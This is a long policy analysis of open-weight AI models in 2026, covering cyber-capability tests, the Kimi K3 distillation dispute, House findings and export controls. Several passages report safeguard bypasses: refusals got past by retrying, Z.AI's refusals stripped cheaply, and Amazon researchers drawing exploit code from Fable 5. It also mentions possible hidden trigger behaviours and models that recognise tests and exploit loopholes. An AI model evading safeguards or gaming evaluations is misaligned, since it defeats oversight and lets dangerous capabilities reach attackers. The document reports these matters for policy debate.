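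A model's price may matter as much as its skill, because a cheap model lets an attacker make more attempts. A full-length attempt on the simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past most of these refusals by trying again.

Later in July the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

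K3 did much worse at the most serious kind of exploit. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 did not in any.

The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Their simulated network had no security staff responding to the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. K3 would probably do worse against a well-defended company, but many schools, clinics and small businesses are not well defended.

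Private security firms rated GLM-5.2 more highly than CAISI did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Graphistry and Semgrep found it on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. These results may be compatible, because ExploitBench tests whether a model can build an attack from a known flaw. If open models are closer to the frontier at finding flaws than at exploiting them, that is mildly good news for defenders.

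Models have quickly become better at simulated network attacks. In August 2025, OpenAI's specially trained version of gpt-oss could not complete any of the company's simulated network attacks without hints. In May 2026, AISI reported that a new version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks. Kimi K3 completed one of them two months later.

By December, the two networks were no longer hard enough. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes three new ones with stronger defences. K3.1 Pro, the open model, matched Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, though neither completed the hardest network. Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights about five months after Mythos 5 came out, so the gap had stayed roughly the same, but downloadable models had become much more capable.

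### Tests of biological ability

The evidence on biology is much thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a novice could succeed with a model's help.

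CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered more often and in more detail than the American models, although it was more cautious than the other Chinese ones. CAISI measured only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, so the answers could have been wrong. Refusals also provide little protection in an open-weight model, since people can remove them. The risk depends on how much information the model can provide about making a pathogen, and whether that information would help someone in a real laboratory.

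Wallace and colleagues came closer to measuring this by training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology. But gpt-oss came out in August 2025, and the joint British and American test of the much stronger Kimi K3 covered only hacking.

Governments therefore know most about the kind of misuse that does less damage per attack. A biological attack would probably involve far fewer attackers, but a single successful one could kill millions. Even a small increase in the chance of success could therefore outweigh a large increase in ordinary hacking. Researchers also can't test the final steps directly without making something dangerous.

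### Documented misuse

Researchers at the security company Dream found in August 2026 that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real attacks. Much of that evidence comes from AI companies' own security analyses.

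AI companies can't see how people use downloaded models, so the small number of confirmed misuse cases involving open weights is weak evidence that such misuse is rare.

The more public test came when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, after a delay that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes to cybersecurity risk. Lambert considered GLM-5.3 the first open model to reach the level of Claude Mythos, but more than a month later he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that even if Mythos's weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more hacking but no sudden collapse.

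Then, in a short period that people called "Black October", researchers disclosed many critical flaws in widely used software, including the code-hosting service GitLab. Reports of hacks increased, and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that emergency response teams were under strain. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He also accepted that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period.

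Lambert is probably right that some of the warnings were too strong. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into criminal hands, and no disaster on that scale had followed the release of GLM-5.3. But two months is a short trial. A jump in disclosures also doesn't show which models people used, or whether attackers or defenders found the flaws first.

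Researchers could make this argument easier to settle by committing to specific predictions. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* contains nine falsifiable predictions about how a major cyber, biological or chemical attack involving AI may happen.

### Who gains more, attackers or defenders

Once someone finds a software flaw, an attacker can exploit it, and the software's developer can fix it for everyone. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. If developers fix those flaws before attackers find them, they will be of little use to attackers.

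But a fix protects only the people who install it, and the Firefox experiment shows that publishing one can also help attackers find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Firefox has more than 200 million users, so even a short delay can leave many people exposed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was one of the original signatories of the July letter, so it has reasons to care about both sides of this argument.

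Amodei argued in Anthropic's statement of 27 July that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, but that defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

### What a four-month head start is worth

Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability and an open model matches it 120 days later. If defenders start work on the first day, the period of danger is:

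days exposed = days needed to defend − 120

The software times below are only illustrations. The vaccine figure of 330 days is roughly the time in 2020 between the publication of the coronavirus's genetic sequence and the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine. The last row assumes two years to develop a vaccine and get it to most people.

| Defence | Days needed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
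| A software company writes a fix in 30 days and customers install it in 30 more | 60 | None, with 60 to spare |
| A hospital can update its equipment only once a year | Up to 365 | Up to 245 |
| Scientists develop a vaccine and regulators authorise it | 330 | 210 |
| Health services also distribute the vaccine widely | 730 | 610 |

A four-month delay could therefore protect many software users if defenders get the closed model early and use it well. This was the reasoning behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and AISI likewise describes the gap as preparation time. The hospital would still be exposed for 245 days, but doubling the gap to eight months would cut that to 125.

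The vaccine rows are too optimistic because scientists can't develop a vaccine for a virus that nobody has identified. A software company can use the closed model to look for flaws in its own product during the 120 days, but vaccine developers may not be able to start until people fall ill. By then the 120 days have passed, and it will take the full 330 days to have a vaccine to distribute.

A delay would still give governments some time to prepare for a biological attack. They could stock protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and require companies that make DNA to check their orders. These measures would help against many viruses. But if Amodei is right about how easy an attack could become, a few extra months would not solve the problem. Developers would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the published weights or not publish them.

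Besides a model's advice, someone making a virus would need materials, equipment and practical skill. If these remain difficult to get, the advice adds less risk. How much risk it adds is one of the most important unanswered questions in the debate, and testing whether a model knows the right facts isn't enough to answer it.

There is also little time to secure software. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that models that dramatically accelerate cyber threats were months away, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

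### Safety researchers who favour openness

Many people who study the dangers of AI also want open models. AISI's Model Transparency team needs access to weights for some of its research, and the institute recognises other benefits of openness. It supports open weights in general, but not the release of every model, because it thinks publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a lasting risk of misuse.

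Kapoor and colleagues also found significant benefits in openness, but they did not say that the risk would always be low. They wanted people who disagreed to specify the threat and what they were comparing the model with, because earlier studies had often made different assumptions.

The two camps also work together. Kapoor and Bommasani belonged to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did Seger and Stephen Casper, whose research on tampering shows how easily people can remove safeguards. The report makes no policy recommendations, but it describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Waiting is riskier with open weights because a government can't reverse a release after the evidence arrives.

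### Anthropic's position

Amodei published his statement during the argument over the July letter. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous abilities a public good.

His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are public. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that Chinese developers train in secret and give only to the army and security services.

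He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious flaws in their behaviour, and thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones in these areas. But he argued that banning American companies from using open weights would achieve nothing, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be among the legitimate businesses the ban would restrict.

Amodei proposed three other measures:

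- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. He thinks China can't train stronger models than America's without American chips.
- Governments should crack down on distillation on an industrial scale, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

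The testing proposal fits the safety argument best because it depends on what a model can do, not on who made it or how they share it. It would also have allowed the release of gpt-oss and most other open models if they had tested well. Amodei accepts that some open-weight models may be safe enough to publish and wants to use tests to decide which ones are.

Tests may not be reliable enough to depend on that heavily. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until the weights are public. Amodei admits that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has its own reasons to prevent them.

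He agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition for some uses and give customers more control. He rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. Neither he nor the signatories offered measurements to settle the disagreement.

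### Whether Anthropic is protecting its business

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic earns its money from closed models, and Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of American models at a much lower price. Amodei replied that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal".

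His opposition to a ban is evidence in his favour, but it doesn't fully answer the charge. Tighter chip controls and action against distillation would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Mandatory tests could keep a strong, cheap rival off the market if its developer couldn't show that the weights were safe to publish. But Anthropic would have to put its own models through the same tests, and it had supported regulation long before K3 appeared.

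Critics also questioned whether Anthropic was the right company to complain about distillation. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported their view that distillation is a normal part of AI development, and that Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The settlement may weaken Anthropic's moral position on copying, but it doesn't affect whether a downloadable model could help someone make a virus.

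OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models, and both signed the letter. Commercial interest alone therefore can't explain why Anthropic did not.

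## The dispute over Chinese open-weight models in the United States

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the American debate over publishing weights is also about China. Critics worry that the models could be misused, as they do with any powerful open model, and that Beijing might gain influence over American companies that build on Chinese weights.

### What control a foreign developer keeps

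Suppose an American company downloads Alibaba's Qwen and runs it on servers in Virginia. Alibaba can't see the requests, change the model or switch it off. Any influence Alibaba has must come from what it put into the weights before release, or from what the American company needs from it later.

A developer could train a model to slant its answers on politics, or to behave differently when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that Chinese models can spread Communist Party ideology and security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Fine-tuning might not remove a hidden behaviour, for the same reason that safety training doesn't remove dangerous knowledge. Ordinary tests could also miss it, because testers would have to guess what triggers it. This possibility is a reason to examine the models more closely, but it isn't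 evidence that any Chinese developer has planted such a behaviour.

Insecure output is easier to measure. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. The report cited independent research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The experiments don't establish why. A developer might have intended the effect, or training a model to avoid those topics might have impaired its other abilities. Either way, a company can check the code for flaws before using it, as it should with code from any model.

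The American company may also come to depend on Alibaba's next release, because its old copy of Qwen will keep working but slowly fall behind. The House committees' chairmen wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. American policy can also interrupt the supply. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Moonshot AI's access to computing power abroad. If the company loses that access, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

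Popular models can influence technical standards because programmers design their tools around them. In March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen had the largest family of models on Hugging Face, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). That shows Qwen is popular, but not whether Alibaba or the Chinese government can use that popularity to influence how other people build AI.

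The last risk, sending data to China, applies only to people who use the developer's own service. According to CyberScoop, an earlier House committee report called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering". Someone who runs DeepSeek's weights on their own machine sends the company no data. Lung reports in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models* that Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, complained that lawmakers were "misunderstanding" this when they questioned his company's use of Qwen. The committees later accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk.

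### Kimi K3 and the events of July 2026

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. According to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026), the company claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model. K3 took first place on a public leaderboard for building web pages. The Nasdaq fell 1.4% that Friday, though MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* described K3 as only partly responsible for a sell-off in technology shares.

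Some of this excitement was premature. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out that K3 had been available for only hours and that early benchmarks and popular demonstrations might exaggerate how reliable it was. Nobody outside Moonshot could inspect the weights yet.

American companies had started moving to Chinese models before K3 appeared. By 18 July the top five models by weekly tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter were all Chinese, and K3 was not among them. The five came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Earlier that month DoorDash's technology chief, Andy Fang, had called a Moonshot model cheaper and "better quality". Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026) added that the German manufacturer Siemens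 was experimenting with Chinese AI.

The Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged it not to cut off their access, and the Chinese Ministry of Commerce repeated this in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026).

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He wrote on X that the company had built "a sophisticated internal platform" that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quoted the post. The White House also threatened sanctions and alleged that Moonshot had used Nvidia chips improperly, according to Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from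 Anthropic* (2026).

Kratsios had made a broader accusation in April, before he named a company and a product in July. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in a memo to federal agencies, he described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, mostly by groups based in China.

The open letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others followed on 24 July, and Anthropic issued a statement opposing a ban on 27 July. Moonshot published K3's weights that month, as promised. Sanctions could still hurt Moonshot or deter companies from hosting K3, but they could not undo the release.

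### Whether Moonshot distilled Claude

Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, answered Kratsios with a joke. He wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported the exchange in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*.

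Xia's argument is weaker than it looks. Fable 5 was already available before a US government order took it offline in June, so Moonshot had more than 15 days. Developers can also add distilled answers after building the base model. A few weeks could be enough to improve an almost finished model, though far too short to train K3's 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation on 27 July as lacking "any actual evidence". It also said that distillation is widespread and that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. These two defences are slightly at odds. Beijing called the threats of sanctions and bans "technological bullying", according to the German broadcaster DW.

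Independent researchers also asked for proof. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reported that some pointed to the lack of evidence and others pointed to K3's technical innovations. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, credited much of K3's success to Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They repeated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3, and added that the company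 had been distilling earlier Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least mid-2025.

The agencies named models and dates, but did not back the individual accusations with account records that outsiders could check. Some details look careless. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. Neither oddity shows that the main accusation is false, but a more careful list would have been more convincing.

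The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.AI had been relying on other companies' models for some of its training. However, this explanation comes from an anonymous source and concerns Z.AI, not Moonshot.

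Moonshot probably trained K3 partly on Claude's answers. The agencies' larger claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, needs much stronger evidence. A developer can use answers from an API to teach a model useful skills, but can't learn from them how to design a system of 896 experts or keep a huge training run going. Z.AI also managed to release GLM-5.4 on 23 November, while GLM-5.5 was held up. The company built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says the new model matches others three or four times that size.

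The complaint is about distilling models without permission. The agencies call distillation "legitimate and useful" in research, and Microsoft, which had a licence to OpenAI's models, distilled its Phi models from them. The Chinese companies allegedly broke the American developers' terms of use and hid who they were. The agencies advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. With the last measure, a developer could mistake a paying customer for a distiller and give them worse answers without telling them.

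### How the House committees investigated

The House inquiry began before K3. In April 2026 Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to two American companies about their use of Chinese models. The companies were Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In July they added the food delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry.

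All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The committees also received classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held private discussions with federal agencies, businesses and academics. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), part of their task was to judge whether American strategy forced companies to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones.

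The two Republican chairmen published the result, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. It runs to 50 pages and has a classified annex. They described the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the cases show how some American firms use Chinese models but not how common each use is.

### The five findings

| Finding | Main public evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, but the use is hard to track | Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models | Downloads don't measure use, and people download from all over the world |
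| Cost, customisation and near-frontier quality drive adoption, and America lacks a good alternative | The best American open-weight model ranked tenth in an independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones | Good evidence of a gap in quality, though rankings change quickly |
| Much of China's apparent progress rests on American models and data | The September advisory, and a *Forbes* report that American firms sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training data a year | Better evidence that distillation happened than that much of China's progress depends on it |
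| China deliberately uses open weights to create dependence, and has begun to charge for it | Government policy, state investment and stricter licences | Shows what the government wants, not that it directs each company's releases |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss some of them | Less secure code on sensitive topics, stronger hacking ability and cheap removal of safeguards | Researchers have measured these, but American open models can lose their safeguards too |

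According to the fifth finding, Z.AI's newest model at the time refused about 95% of harmful requests, but testers cut that to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. An American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

The chairmen concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as hacking. In their own example, the gap is five months, within the range British and American testers had already found. More importantly, the ability Anthropic kept from the public in April was available to download by September.

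Public reports describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to these reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. This is one of the clearest known cases of serious misuse of open weights. But nothing in the reports suggests that DeepSeek controlled or knew about the break-ins, so they support the safety case against open weights more than the fear of Chinese control.

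The committees also found Chinese military documents that mention some of the models American companies use. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training centre required DeepSeek. Another military project called for models from four developers to run on a network with no internet connection. The Chinese army evidently finds the models useful and expects them to work when cut off from their developers. The same ability to run without the developer protects Airbnb's data.

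### What the three companies' cases show

Airbnb runs its own versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash have paid Chinese developers nothing and have no contracts with them, so their use of Chinese models would not show up in any figures on spending or trade.

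DoorDash engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in what it called a "non-trivial" way. It set the threshold for "non-trivial" at $5,000 in computing and running costs, so all 25 together might have cost as little as $125,000. One model was built so deeply into a larger system that replacing it could take six months, but DoorDash could move most of its other uses almost immediately.

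Cursor's customers had less chance to know what they were using. Anysphere sold Composer 2 as its own flagship model, but had built it on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer worked it out. Anysphere may have had good commercial reasons to use Moonshot's model, but a bank or defence contractor choosing a coding tool would surely want to know which model it was built on.

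The chairmen compared Chinese open-weight models to the telecoms equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen think the problem could be worse with AI, because people can copy, adapt and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from.

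They are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a mobile phone mast, but it may also be much easier to replace. To remove Qwen, a company has to test another model and adjust its software, rather than send engineers up thousands of masts. DoorDash's answers suggest that the switch is usually quick. The comparison with radios works best for products like Composer 2, whose buyers can't replace a Chinese model if they don't know it is there.

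### What the committees recommended

The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want a national effort to build American open-weight models, a standard way to record where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically and act against companies that distil American ones.

They would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk jobs in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They are much milder than the ban the administration considered in July. Airbnb, for example, could presumably keep using Qwen to summarise support calls.

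The bill of materials is the best-supported proposal, because the Cursor case shows the problem it would solve. It would also be useful for models from any country. The limits on federal use are based more on caution than on evidence of harm, but caution makes sense where a hidden flaw could do great damage and the buyer can afford a more expensive model.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, doubts that businesses will be careful without such rules. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes him as saying that they would "ignore security and safety issues" to save money at the start.

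### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

The Chinese government gives two reasons for openness. The commerce ministry wrote in July that Chinese AI companies give equal weight to "technological self-reliance" and "open cooperation". The State Council, China's cabinet, has told the country to build an open-source AI community with "international influence". In a passage quoted by the House chairmen, researchers at a state academy more bluntly described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", which roughly means making a product cheap to adopt and hard to leave.

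The US-China commission found that China's approach to general-purpose AI concentrates on practical goals such as making factories more productive. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, similarly told Congress that reaching AGI is not Chinese policymakers' main aim. Openness helps with the practical goals because more users adapt and improve an open model, which attracts still more users.

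None of this proves that a government plan explains what each company does. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes a varied group of developers that includes start-ups and giants such as Alibaba and Baidu. These developers also have a commercial reason to publish their weights, since doing so lets them win users who don't trust them. Many foreign companies would never send customer data to a server in China, but Airbnb was willing to run a Chinese model on American servers.

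However, it doesn't make those users pay. The chairmen say that leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and survive with help from state funds and subsidised computing. They read K3's licence, which requires large hosting businesses to negotiate with Moonshot, as the start of a plan to charge customers who have become dependent. The licence could equally be an ordinary attempt by a loss-making start-up to raise revenue. The effect on an American company that wants the next model is much the same under either explanation.

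### What a ban would and would not do

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that a ban on Chinese models would mostly hurt Americans. It compares the models to Chinese electric cars, which high US tariffs keep out of the country. American buyers have paid higher prices for less choice, while Chinese carmakers have quickly taken over markets elsewhere. Brookings expects a ban on the models to invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate.

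The comparison with cars understates how hard a ban would be to enforce, because customs officers can stop a car at a port but anyone can download a model. As *Semafor*'s technology editor put it, you "can't stop software at the border". Criminals would ignore a ban, as Amodei pointed out, so it would not prevent attacks like those on the South Korean banks.

A ban could also take away tools that defenders use. When Claude refused much of the work after Hugging Face's July break-in, the company turned to a compressed version of Z.AI's GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had prepared. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such a model counts as Chinese, which is a hard question.

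Brookings also wrote in August that people who want restrictions usually offer "little to no supporting evidence" of a threat to national security. That was a fair criticism of the July debate, but it is less fair now because the September advisory and the November findings contain real evidence, especially about hacking. Most of that evidence concerns what anyone can do with the models, which an American ban wouldn't change. A ban would do more about hidden behaviour and dependence, since a company that doesn't use a Chinese model can't suffer from either, but the evidence for those risks is the weakest so far.

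Both sides would prefer American companies to have a good open-weight model. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) argues that the United States bet on leading through frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

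Publicity alone is unlikely to change many minds at companies like DoorDash, which had already tested the Chinese models and liked the results. To switch, they would need an American model of similar quality that they could download, adapt and run for about the same cost. Somebody would have to pay to train that model and its successors.

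## How governments regulate access to weights

A government can influence who uses a powerful model at five points: when the developer gets chips and trains the model, when it sends private weights elsewhere, when it decides whether to publish them, when other companies host the published file, and when people use it. The American government has done the most at the first two, but controls there have little effect on who uses a model that people have already downloaded.

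| Point of control | Legal tool | Whom it binds | Does it work after publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and training | US export licences for advanced chips | Chip sellers and the data centres they supply | It can delay the next model but can't recall this one |
| Transfer of closed weights | Export licences, including a US rule from January 2025 that is no longer in force | The developer and any company that stores its weights | No |
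| Decision to publish | Duties under the European Union's AI Act; the US has no general licensing law | The developer | No, because the developer has already decided |
| Hosting | Sanctions, liability for hosts, or a ban on models that fail tests, all still proposals in the US | Hosting sites and cloud companies within the state's reach | Partly, and best for very large models |
| Use | Computer crime laws; EU rules for high-risk uses | Users, and companies that build the model into products | Yes, if the authorities can find the user |

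Laws on how AI is used apply regardless of who made the model or who holds a copy. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting computer crimes involving AI under existing laws. But prosecutors usually act after an attack, and they need to catch the attacker.

### Chips and training

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude and of using restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

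The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these export controls. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to a company that is based in China or has a Chinese parent. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, except for qualifying American-owned buyers.

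The rule may delay the successors to Kimi K3. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead, and K3's strong results support that view. But the controls probably do have some effect, since Moonshot reportedly expects much longer gaps between releases if it loses its computing power abroad.

### The January 2025 rule on closed weights

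On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended export controls to model weights. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to export or transfer weights anywhere in the world if they belonged to a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The rule sorted countries into tiers, with the United States and close allies at the top. Developers could not send these weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the top tier could store them, and their data centres had to meet strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

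The rule exempted published weights. According to the policy site Tech Policy Press, the practical reason is that nobody can contain a file's distribution after publication. Somewhat oddly, a developer might need a licence to send its weights to one secure data centre abroad but could post them on the internet without one. Still, the rule covered weights that developers were trying to keep private, and licensing could limit the spread of those.

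The AI Diffusion Rule never had much effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. BIS stopped enforcing the rule but didn't formally repeal it until November 2026, Gayed reported in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). In August 2025 Kratsios also suggested that the government opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

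### How Commerce took two closed models offline

Ten months later, the same administration used export controls on two closed models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one.

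On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to two of its models, including foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

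The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence, starting immediately and without public consultation. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the findings minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one exploit. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the marginal risk was close to zero and the order did almost nothing to reduce what attackers could do, though the company had an obvious interest in that result.

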